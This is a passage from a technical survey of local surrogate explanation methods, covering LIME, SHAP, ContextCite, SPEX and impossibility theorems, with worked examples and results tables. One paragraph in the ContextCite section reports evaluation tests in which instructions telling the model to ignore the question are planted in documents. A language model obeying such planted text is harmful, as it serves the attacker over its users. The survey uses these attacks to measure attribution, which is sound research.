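|---|---|---|---|---|---|
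| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Network | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS reoffending | GAM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS reoffending | Network | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| FICO home-equity credit | GAM | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| FICO home-equity credit | Network | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.001 |
| MNIST digits | Network | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.049 |

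SHAP's near-perfect scores follow from the argument above. Its largest error is on the digits, whose 120 pixels have too many combinations to try them all. LIME did much worse on the GAMs than on the networks. The position of zero may again be responsible, because moving a constant from one term to another changes the true scores but not the model, and LIME's contributions are not corrected for this. The size of the gap remains unexplained.

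The Boston data contain a column based on the proportion of Black residents in each town, and the network's price predictions depended on it. SHAP reproduced this effect closely, LIME found its average size but not how it varied between towns, and MAPLE missed it. Someone who used LIME to check this model for discrimination would have learned little about how race affected particular predictions.

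### Noise features and redundant features

In Hall's simulation, either the surrogate or the boosted tree model was at fault when a noise feature got the most credit at the high prediction. The rule that generated the data assigned the label 1 when

$$x_1x_4 + |x_8|\,x_9^2 \ge 0.42 ,$$

and Hall then switched about 15 per cent of the labels. Hall investigated the noise feature with tree SHAP, which calculates Shapley values from the structure of the trees and needs no surrogate.

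Tree SHAP gave the noise feature little credit at the high prediction, so the surrogate was probably wrong there. Hall suggests that the feature happened to correlate with the model's output in that neighbourhood. At the median prediction, the surrogate and tree SHAP both gave the same noise feature substantial credit, and tree SHAP ranked it above $x_1$, which is part of the rule. The tree model had probably learned to rely on noise, in which case the surrogate was correct.

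In theory, this rule is difficult for a linear surrogate. If the features are independent and symmetric around zero, the average slope of the rule's left-hand side is zero with respect to each of the four relevant features. Hall helped the surrogate by binning exactly those four, which Shapley values had already identified. Even with this help, the surrogate explained 72 per cent of the variance at the low prediction, 57 per cent at the median and 40 per cent at the high one.

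Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, also compared explanations with both the data and the model. They simulated three informative features and seven redundant ones, made by mixing the informative features with varying amounts of noise. They then trained a random forest and ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 instances. For each run, they checked whether LIME's top three features matched a reference set, which was either the three informative features or the three that ranked highest in the forest.

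Their score, the weight of evidence, is the log-odds of a match across runs minus the log-odds expected beforehand. They set the prior probability of a match to $1/2^3 = 1/8$, so if a fraction $p$ of the runs match, the score is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log 7 .$$

A match in 40 of 50 runs gives 3.3, and a match in every run gives infinity. The prior makes the score stricter than a comparison with chance. A random choice of three features from ten matches a given set only one time in 120, so an explainer that matched in 10 per cent of runs would do far better than chance but still get a negative score.

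When the redundant features contained little noise, LIME agreed much more with the forest than with the informative features. The forest was using the redundant features, and LIME reported this. With at least 70 per cent noise in the mixture, the forest had to rely on the informative features and the two scores converged. (Whether an explanation should reflect the data or the model is a question for a later section.)

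Between 50 and 70 per cent noise, LIME agreed more with the informative features than with the forest's feature ranking. Narrowing the bandwidth at 65 per cent noise brought the two scores closer together. Conti and colleagues suggest that the default neighbourhood was too wide for a linear surrogate to follow the forest's curved surface. That is plausible, but the forest's ranking appears to be a single global one, and a correct explanation of one instance need not match it. The study is therefore better evidence of agreement with the forest's overall ranking than of recovery of local effects.

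### Are these models too simple?

People want surrogates to explain complex models such as neural networks and forests, since a linear regression can be explained without one. Rahnama and colleagues accept that a good score on a simple model may not carry over to a complex one, but they argue that an explainer that fails on simple models is very unlikely to be accurate on complex ones. Carmichael and Scheirer similarly say that their test can identify poor explainers but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models.

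The argument is sound when the failure comes from the explainer. Quartile bins hide differences within a bin, and a straight line misses a symmetric curve, however many such terms the model has. The argument doesn't apply when the explainer and the test measure contributions from different zero points, as they do for one-hot columns. LIME also scored much better on the additive networks than on the GAMs for the same data, so a complex model can be easier to explain than a simple one.

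Good scores on additive models are also weak evidence, because these models lack the interactions between terms that make LIME's coefficients depend on the neighbourhood. In Amoukou and Brunel's switching model, each of the two sums is a linear model of the kind that LIME usually recovers, but LIME's explanations barely indicated which sum was active.

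## Do sparse surrogates find what a language model relied on?

An analyst who knows a model's formula can check a surrogate's coefficients against it. A language model that answers a question from documents has no such formula, but its users often want to know which sentences an answer depended on. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named this task *context attribution* in *ContextCite* and used a lasso surrogate for it.

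The interpretable features are called *sources*. Each is usually one sentence, and its flag is 1 if the sentence stays in the text given to the model. A source can influence an answer without supporting it, and vice versa. For example, if the model misreads a sentence and states a wrong date, nothing in the documents supports the date, but the misread sentence still led to it. ContextCite estimates influence, defined as how much less likely the answer becomes when the source is removed.

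### ContextCite step by step

Let $C$ be the documents, $Q$ the question and $R$ the answer that the model has already given.

1. Split $C$ into $d$ sources.
2. Draw $n$ random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with probability 1/2.
3. For each subset $v$, delete the other sources and compute the probability that the model would give the original answer, $f(v) = p(R \mid C_v, Q)$.
4. Convert each probability to log-odds, for the reasons in the section on output scales.
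5. Fit a lasso to the flags, with every subset weighted equally.
6. Report each source's coefficient as its score.

In step 3, the model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the old answer rather than writing a new one, and $f(v)$ is the product of these probabilities. To explain one sentence of a longer answer, the analyst multiplies only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place. The analyst can therefore use the same queries to explain every sentence in the answer.

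Unlike LIME, ContextCite does not weight samples by distance. Apart from the effects of the penalty and sampling noise, each coefficient is the difference of means described earlier, measured in log-odds on documents with about half of their other sentences removed.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from 98 sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the surrogate to 32 subsets of them. The surrogate gave two sentences most of the credit. The log-odds fell into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing those two sentences. Removing both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate suits this case well.

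### Few sources, few queries

The lasso assumes that most sources don't matter. To test this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed one source at a time and counted it as relevant if the probability of the model's statement changed by a factor of at least two. For Llama-3-8B's news summaries and answers from Wikipedia articles, the number of relevant sources was often small even when the documents had many sentences. The count is probably somewhat too low, because when the documents give a fact twice, removing either mention changes the probability little, so neither is counted.

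They also measured prediction error on subsets not used for fitting. The lasso was accurate with only a few dozen queries, and least squares needed more. With 98 sources, least squares has no unique solution below 99 queries. The lasso threshold from the earlier section, about $2s\log(d-s)$ queries for $s$ relevant sources out of $d$, gives 27 queries for three relevant sources out of 98 and 36 for four. So 32 queries is reasonable for statements that depend on two or three sentences, although the threshold strictly applies only to Gaussian columns.

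Small non-zero scores are less trustworthy. ContextCite fixes the lasso penalty at 0.01, which would subtract only 0.04 from each coefficient if applied directly to the flags. By the earlier rough formula, with 98 sources and 32 queries, a penalty this small excludes irrelevant sources only if the surrogate's typical error is below about 0.04 in log-odds. Errors are probably larger than that in practice, so some sources near the bottom of the list will be there by chance.

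### Checks that replace the known effects

Without true coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues score an explanation by what happens when sources are removed. The *top-k drop* is the fall in the answer's log-probability after deleting the $k$ highest-scoring sources:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{\text{without top } k}, Q).$$

The *linear datamodeling score* tests predictions for fresh random subsets of the sources. The analyst adds up the scores of the sources that remain in each subset, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities across subsets. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still describes these two measures as the existing ways to evaluate such scores.

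Redundant sources cause trouble for both. Suppose an answer's log-odds are 6 points higher if at least one of $m$ equivalent sentences is present, and nothing else matters. The surrogate's coefficient for each sentence is $6/2^{m-1}$, and the best linear surrogate explains $m/(2^m-1)$ of the variance.

| Equivalent sentences | Effect of removing one | Surrogate's coefficient, each | Variance explained | Chance that 32 subsets never omit them all |
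|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 100% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 43% | 1% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.38 | 16% | 36% |

The surrogate still finds both sentences when two are equivalent, but with five, the answer would never become less likely in more than a third of runs, so every coefficient would be zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail when many sources repeat the same information, and advise users to hold out a few subsets to check the fit.

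The top-k drop can even score the worse explanation higher. If the two-sentence case also includes a third sentence that raises the log-odds by 0.5 on its own, the surrogate ranks the equivalent pair first, and deleting its top source changes nothing. A method that ranks the third sentence first gets a drop of about 0.5, so it scores higher at $k = 1$. The surrogate's list produces the large drop only at $k = 2$.

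The linear datamodeling score handles the pair better but is insensitive to weak sources. If two sentences add 6 and 1 to the log-odds, an explanation that omits the weaker one still gets a rank correlation of 0.89. The score also measures almost exactly what ContextCite was fitted to do, which gives ContextCite an advantage over methods fitted differently or not fitted at all. The top-k drop is a more independent test because it removes only a few sentences, while the subsets used to fit ContextCite lack about half.

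Both checks also delete sentences, as the fit does, and deleting a sentence can change what the sentences around it mean. If the documents say that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that "he" often visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

### How ContextCite scored

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both checks on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets: questions about single Wikipedia articles, HotpotQA questions that require facts from several documents, and news summaries. They compared ContextCite with four alternatives: removing one source at a time, averaging the model's attention weights, measuring gradients, and comparing each source's meaning with the answer's. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat all four. No method can beat removing one source at a time at $k = 1$, since that finds the largest single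 drop by definition. Attention did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also found more influential sources than KernelSHAP, especially with few queries.

ContextCite's linear datamodeling scores were lower when the sources were single words, though it still matched or beat the alternatives. The paper suggests that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words interact more than sentences do.

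Tests with planted instructions come closer to having a known correct answer. The analyst hides a command in a document, such as an order to ignore the question, and keeps the cases where the model obeys. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90 per cent of handwritten attacks and 85 per cent of optimised ones, with only about 20 cases of each. This is good evidence that the method detects a single overwhelming influence, but most answers depend less strongly on their sources.

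ContextCite probably found the right cause in one case that looked like a failure. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, that contained an optimised attack, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the attack.

### Passage or memory

A language model may have learned the answer in training, in which case ContextCite should give a supporting passage a low score, because the answer stays likely without it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether such scores distinguish between claims that a model took from a passage and claims that it had learned in training. It measured this by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

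ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 subsets per claim. The reported interval runs from 0.41 to 0.61, so if it is a 95 per cent interval, as is customary, this score is hard to distinguish from the 0.541 of simple one-at-a-time removal. Removing the whole context did better, scoring between 0.619 and 0.751 across six models. The paper's explanation is that deleting a passage withdraws support from every candidate answer and doesn't force the model to choose between the passage's value and its own. A high ContextCite score for a passage therefore shows that the answer is more likely when the passage is present, but not that the model got the answer from it.

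### Cheaper one-at-a-time removal

The *leave-one-out* score of a source is the fall in the answer's log-probability when only that source is missing. It needs no surrogate, but it takes one query per source plus one for the full context. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, approximate it with several shortcuts that analysts can combine:

- Reuse the stored calculations for the text before the deleted source. This saves about half of the computation in theory and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice.
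- Remove whole paragraphs first, keep those with the largest effects, and then test only their sentences.
- Calculate the scores with a smaller model from the same family, using the large model's answer.
- Use the small model to discard unpromising sources, then score the rest with the large model.

On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. The combined shortcuts can be more than 300 times as fast as exact calculation. Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation. But they defined accuracy as finding the sources with unusually large leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite doesn't try to estimate. The comparison shows that AttriBoT is a much more efficient way to get leave-one-out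 scores, but doesn't establish which method's scores better describe what the model relied on.

Redundancy also affects the paragraph shortcut. If two sentences in one paragraph each suffice, their separate scores are zero, but removing the whole paragraph has a large effect. Such redundancy within a paragraph was probably uncommon on HotpotQA, where paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the sums of their sentence scores. If the equivalent sentences are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs look unimportant and the method may discard them.

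Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give a guarantee that ContextCite and AttriBoT lack. They turn removal into a dial that gradually suppresses a token's attention scores, and expand the model's output as a power series in the dial settings. One gradient gives all the first-order effects exactly. Random combinations of tokens then provide estimates of the higher-order effects, and the algorithm queries the most uncertain tokens directly. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability, all the leave-one-out values have an error of order $\varepsilon$ with probability 0.99 after a number of evaluations proportional to

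$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon},$$

which doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. Even a perfect estimate would still give zero to each of two equivalent sources.

### Weights that carry across examples

ContextCite fits a new surrogate for every answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn one set of weights per language model. Their method, AT2, uses the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. If $A_h(i)$ is head $h$'s total attention to source $i$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, the source's score is

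$$\sum_h \theta_h A_h(i).$$

The coefficients $\theta_h$ are the same for every question. To learn them, AT2 deletes random sources from each of 2,000 training examples, 32 times per example. It then chooses the coefficients whose predictions correlate best with the resulting log-odds. This can give large coefficients to heads that reflect which text the model uses and small ones to uninformative heads.

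Training AT2 takes about 64,000 queries, as many as explaining 2,000 answers with 32 queries each. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one query. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as separate surrogates fitted with many queries, even though plain average attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

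These results suggest that the relation between attention and deletion effects is fairly consistent within a model. However, they come from the same two removal checks, so the evaluation of AT2 has the same limitations. AT2 also needs access to the attention weights, whereas ContextCite does not.

### Adding interactions

A linear surrogate cannot show whether two sources are substitutes or only work together. Suppose again that the answer gains 6 points of log-odds. If either of two sentences is enough, each gets a coefficient of 3. If the answer needs both, each also gets 3. The cases differ only in the intercept and in the product term that the surrogate leaves out. With $s_j = 1$ for a sentence that is present and $-1$ for one that is missing, the two functions are

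$$\text{either:}\quad 4.5 + 1.5\,s_1 + 1.5\,s_2 - 1.5\,s_1s_2,$$

$$\text{both:}\quad 1.5 + 1.5\,s_1 + 1.5\,s_2 + 1.5\,s_1s_2 .$$

The sign of the last term distinguishes them. A sum of this kind is called a Fourier expansion, and for $d$ flags it has $2^d$ possible terms. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few terms are large and that each of these involves few features. It chooses the deletions so that the terms fall into groups whose coefficients add up. When a group contains only one large term, shifting the pattern of deletions flips that term's sign in a sequence that identifies the features involved. SPEX decodes this sequence with an error-correcting code, a technique for reading messages sent over noisy channels.

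SPEX predicted a model's outputs after random deletions from the input up to 20 per cent better than methods that give each feature a single score. In the review phrase "never fails to impress", those methods assigned positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX identified the pair as a double negative. On HotpotQA, SPEX also recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that SPEX finds what the model relied on, because a model can answer from memory or from a different sentence.

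The main drawback of SPEX is that it needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold. In the interactions that SPEX had found, when a group of features had a large joint term, the smaller groups formed by dropping one feature usually had large terms too. Boosted decision trees learn such nested patterns efficiently, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs and extracts the largest Fourier terms from them. About 200 terms were enough in the two tasks tested for this. Exclusive-or has a joint term without any smaller ones, so the trees could have difficulty with it.

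Butler and colleagues' comparison of ProxySPEX with an ordinary lasso helps to show how much accuracy a linear surrogate loses. They used between $2d\log_2 d$ and $8d\log_2 d$ queries, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 sentences. The lasso's accuracy levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept improving, and the gap averaged about 15 to 25 per cent across four data sets, including HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. More queries would not have closed the gap, because the remaining error came from interactions. ContextCite's good results with 32 queries are compatible with this, since a linear surrogate can rank the main sources well and still miss how they combine.

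### Reasoning and agent transcripts

Long transcripts pose a different problem because a model's own earlier text becomes a source. Suppose a document gives a birth year, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the preceding sentence remains in place and the model can derive the age from it.

AT2 again performed about as well as separate surrogates with many queries when used to trace a model's answers to statements in its written reasoning. This test used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning text often restates intermediate results, however, so deleting one statement may have little effect even if the result it contains was essential.

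*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces such dependencies backwards through conversations with tool-using agents. It finds the turns that a statement appears to depend on, then does the same for those turns until it reaches what the user or system supplied. In one airline conversation, the agent promised a full refund from travel insurance. A single pass pointed to a message that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. Repeated tracing led back to the customer's health reason and the booking record.

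Repeating the process improved every attribution method tested, including ContextCite. With the two strongest attention-based methods, the share of original sources found in one set of customer-service transcripts rose from 18 to 87 per cent on average. Language models drew up the reference answers, and people partly checked them. These answers record where the information came from, but not what the agent would have done without it. GPT-4.1 produced the transcripts and smaller open models supplied the attributions, so the scores measure how well a second model can reconstruct the source of a claim, not what GPT-4.1 relied on.

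None of these studies fits a sparse surrogate to a frontier model released in 2026. ContextCite's largest test used Llama-3-70B, and the only closed language model in SPEX was GPT-4o mini, used in a single case study of a modified trolley problem. ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer, so it can't work as designed with a service that returns only text.

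## What can no local surrogate settle?

Access to a model's probabilities would remove only some obstacles. Even with unlimited queries and no sampling noise, a local surrogate describes one model over one neighbourhood, with one number per feature. Users often draw wider conclusions from those numbers about other inputs or the world that produced the data.

### No explanation suits every neighbourhood

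Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common explanation methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the explained model $f$ by minimising an expected loss,

$$g^* = \underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f, g, x, \xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the random change that turns the instance $x$ into a perturbed sample. The methods differ only in how they draw the samples and in what the linear model has to match.

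| Method | Perturbed samples | Linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | features kept or set to zero, weighted by distance | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | features kept or set to zero, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | changes in output |
| C-LIME | instance plus Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | instance plus Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Plain gradient | the same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | gradients |
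| Integrated gradients | instance multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × input | the same, with the number close to 1 | gradients |

Two of these methods can therefore disagree about a prediction without either having made an error, because they approximate the model on different samples.

Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the family $G$ can achieve over all inputs,

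$$d(f,G) = \min_{g\in G}\,\max_{x}\,\ell(f,g,x).$$

However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of an instance, its largest error in some other neighbourhood of that instance is at least $d(f,G)$. In the proof, this other neighbourhood consists of samples along the straight line from the instance to the input where the explanation's error is largest.

The running example, $f(z) = 0.5\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0.3\,z_3z_4$, shows the conflict. If the neighbourhood contains only the full message and the copies with one word missing, the surrogate

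$$g(z) = -0.3 + 0.5\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0.3\,z_3 + 0.3\,z_4$$

fits perfectly. When the third and fourth words are both missing, it predicts 0.4 and the model outputs 0.7. The equal-weight surrogate from the earlier section is off by 0.075 everywhere, and no linear surrogate has a smaller worst-case error. An analyst can have exact answers for single deletions or moderate errors for all deletions, but not exact answers for all of them.

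The theorem makes no assumption about the type of model, but its guarantee is weak. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may extend to inputs that no user cares about. For example, an applicant who can change her debts only slightly is not harmed if her explanation fails for millionaires. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until the analyst has specified a neighbourhood. The best explanation is then the one fitted to that neighbourhood.

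### Choosing a method by what it can recover

The theorem rules nothing out when $f$ itself belongs to $G$, because $d(f,G)$ is then zero. Han and colleagues use this case to choose between methods. They argue that if the explained model is linear, a good method should return that model for at least one setting of the method's noise.

With continuous features, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient pass this test. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. In the opening section's credit model, the first three assign debts 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and the other five assign 2.0. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for continuous data and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for 0/1 data. They found none of the eight suitable for features with several discrete values.

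Under this rule, "true effect" means the coefficient (0.5) rather than the term (2.0), two of the meanings given in the opening section. An applicant who wants to know how much her debts contributed may prefer the term. The analyst can also get the coefficient from 0/1 perturbations by fitting the surrogate to the features' actual values instead of the flags.

A stronger argument against 0/1 perturbations is that they test each feature at only two values. If the model is $\sin(wx)$ and the instance has $wx = \pi$, the output is zero whether the feature keeps its value or is set to zero, so no number of such samples will reveal that the model uses it. But passing the test on linear models doesn't mean a method will work on other models. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both pass, yet they return zero for every feature of a tree ensemble.

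Han and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets with only continuous features. One, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 records with 20 features for predicting life expectancy, and the other, HELOC, has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 24 features. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, then explained 100 predictions per model. On the WHO regression, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and the two multiplicative gradient methods recovered the weights times the inputs. Results were similar for the logistic regression on HELOC.

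They then changed the features that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how far the prediction moved. Which methods did best depended largely on how they changed the features. Methods built on zeroing or scaling did best when they set the features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise.

### The same attribution, opposite behaviour

Specifying the neighbourhood doesn't help if the attribution also depends on inputs outside it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that their designers usually present as strengths. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline, such as the training data or a single reference input. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature terms,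 each feature gets the attribution its term would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Together, the two properties fix the attribution in an additive model:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr],$$

where $X_j$ is a value drawn from the baseline. The formula contains the term's value at the instance and its average over the baseline, but not its slope at the instance.

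The refused applicant has debts of 4, and the baseline is a typical applicant with debts of 2. The attribution for debts is the debt term's value at 4 minus its value at 2. The next table gives four possible debt terms in a bank's risk score, with straight lines between the points.

| Model | At 2 | At 3.5 | At 4 | At 4.5 | Near the applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | rises | 0.8 |
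| B | 0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | falls | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | flat | 0.8 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | rises, exactly as in A | 0 |

Paying off a little debt lowers the applicant's risk score under model A, raises it under B and leaves it unchanged under C, yet the attribution for debts is 0.8 in all three. Model D behaves exactly like A near the applicant, but its attribution for debts is zero. We therefore can't infer anything about a model's slope near 4 from the attribution.

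Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any pair of local behaviours and any attribution. They treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test, in which the user sees only the attributions and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the instance. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any complete and linear method,

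$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 ,$$

and a user who ignores the attributions and flips a coin already reaches 1.

The theorem requires that the feature vary continuously around the instance and that part of the baseline lie outside the interval of interest. The class of possible models must also contain every function that has the chosen behaviour near the instance and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this last condition, but linear models don't. For a linear model, the attribution determines the slope whenever the feature differs from its baseline average.

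The theorem describes the worst case, and networks trained on real data may never resemble model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also give a result about averages. They take the curves $ax^n - x$, draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and show that for certain baselines the attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope in 25 to 50 per cent of cases.

They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, training ten networks on each. One task was to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and the other was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Both tasks considered changes of up to a tenth of the feature's range in each direction. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular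 tasks, but every method was close to chance on images. This is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models, though small changes in single pixels are a hard test for any method.

### Does the theorem cover LIME?

The theorem applies directly to KernelSHAP, a local surrogate, when it returns exact Shapley values computed with replacement values drawn from background data. LIME is neither complete nor linear in the required sense, and Bilodeau and colleagues list it among the methods outside the theorem.

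Their construction still works against many LIME-type surrogates because its models are additive. With 0/1 flags, no penalty and a reference value of 2 for debts, the coefficient is again the term's value at 4 minus its value at 2, which is 0.8 for models A, B and C. Quartile bins don't help, because raising the term for customers with low debts lowers her coefficient without changing the model near her.

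A surrogate fitted to raw values with narrow Gaussian noise avoids this problem. With a standard deviation of 0.1, its slopes for A, B and C are 0.4, −1 and 0, which are all correct. Almost all its samples fall between 3.5 and 4.5, so the model's behaviour elsewhere barely affects the slopes unless the model is extremely steep there. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a related result for the plain gradient, which identifies sensitivity perfectly if the changes of interest are small enough. But this narrow surrogate would mislead an applicant who planned to halve her debts.

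Their experiments used this continuous version of LIME, with 100 Gaussian samples, a ridge penalty and no flags. As they define it, the surrogate has no intercept, and the penalty is ten times the noise variance. If the model always outputs 1, this fit assigns a coefficient of about 0.39 to a feature whose value is 2, whereas a surrogate with an intercept would assign zero. Their results may therefore understate how well a well-fitted Gaussian surrogate can perform.

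### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model to answer it. To learn whether a small change in debts would help the applicant, an analyst can query the bank's model at 3.5 and 4.5, which is enough to distinguish A, B and C.

Questions about several features at once take more. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output can rise by at least $\varepsilon$ when $p$ features each increase by up to $\delta$, and the output never changes by more than $L$ times the largest change in any feature. The simplest test draws $n$ random points in that region and reports sensitivity if the output rises at any of them. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

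$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \bigl(\tfrac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\bigr)^p\Bigr)^n .$$

For $L = 1$, a rise of 0.01 and changes of up to 0.05, five queries give a 92 per cent chance of detection with one feature. A chance of about 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries with ten features and about 200 million with twenty. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing the queries does much better in the worst case.

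Direct queries are therefore best for narrow questions. A negative result is informative only if the model's steepness has a limit, and a tree ensemble has no such limit because its output jumps. The applicant usually can't query the bank's model, so someone else has to choose the question for her. A surrogate's one remaining advantage is that it can suggest which questions to check when nobody knows where to start.

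### Effects in the model and effects in the data

An explanation can describe the model perfectly and still be wrong about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, mostly in business research. They judged that 42.5 per cent of the papers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data, for example by reading SHAP values as a guide to what customers want. The share was 16.1 per cent in the leading journals.

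To find out how often this goes wrong, they simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each. The outcomes came from known formulas with linear, squared and interaction terms, and the data sets varied in the number of features, the correlation between them, and the numbers of squared and interaction terms. On each data set, Wang and colleagues trained several types of model, kept the most accurate, explained it with SHAP and LIME, and computed two scores:

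- *Direction alignment* is the share of small changes to a feature for which the explanation and the true formula agree on whether the outcome rises or falls. Random signs would score about 0.5.
- *Strength alignment* is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the explained model and their importance in the true formula. Random rankings would score about 0.

Average alignment was high for LIME and higher for SHAP, but the scores had long lower tails. LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5 on the worst data sets, no better than guessing the signs. SHAP's strength alignment also fell to about 0.5, which on that measure's scale is a poor ranking but well above chance.

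For LIME, the "true" importance in the strength score came from running LIME on the true formula. The score therefore does not penalise LIME for missing an effect in both the formula and the trained model. It measures how far the model departs from the data, not whether LIME describes either correctly. The simulations were also favourable because the features included every systematic cause of the outcome, which is rarely true of real data.

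### Why accurate models can disagree

In Wang and colleagues' simulations, more accurate models had better explanations. Each gain of 0.05 in accuracy went with a gain of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction alignment, but high accuracy didn't guarantee alignment. Of the data properties they varied, correlation between features reduced alignment the most.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose an outcome equals total debts plus noise with a variance of 4, and the card balance has no effect of its own. Both features are standardised, with a correlation of $\rho$. One model predicts the outcome from debts alone and has an expected squared error of 4. Another uses the card balance in place of debts, which adds the average squared difference between the two features:

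$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\text{debts} - \text{card balance})^2\bigr] = 2(1-\rho).$$

With uncorrelated features, the second model's error is 6, and any reasonable test would reject it. With $\rho = 0.95$, its error is 4.1. On 200 test cases, the difference between the two models' errors has a standard error of about 0.09, so the models are barely distinguishable. Training might produce either model, or any mixture of the two.

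A perfect surrogate for the second model attributes the prediction entirely to the card balance. That is correct for a lender who has to report what the model based its score on, but wrong for a researcher studying why people default. More perturbed samples can't correct the researcher's conclusion, because the surrogate is not fitted to the outcomes.

Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. For each data set, Wang and colleagues compared ten models whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of one another. On average, a feature's rank varied across the ten models by about 10 per cent of the number of features, but some features' ranks varied much more. In one data set with 20 features, one model ranked a feature first and another ranked it eleventh.

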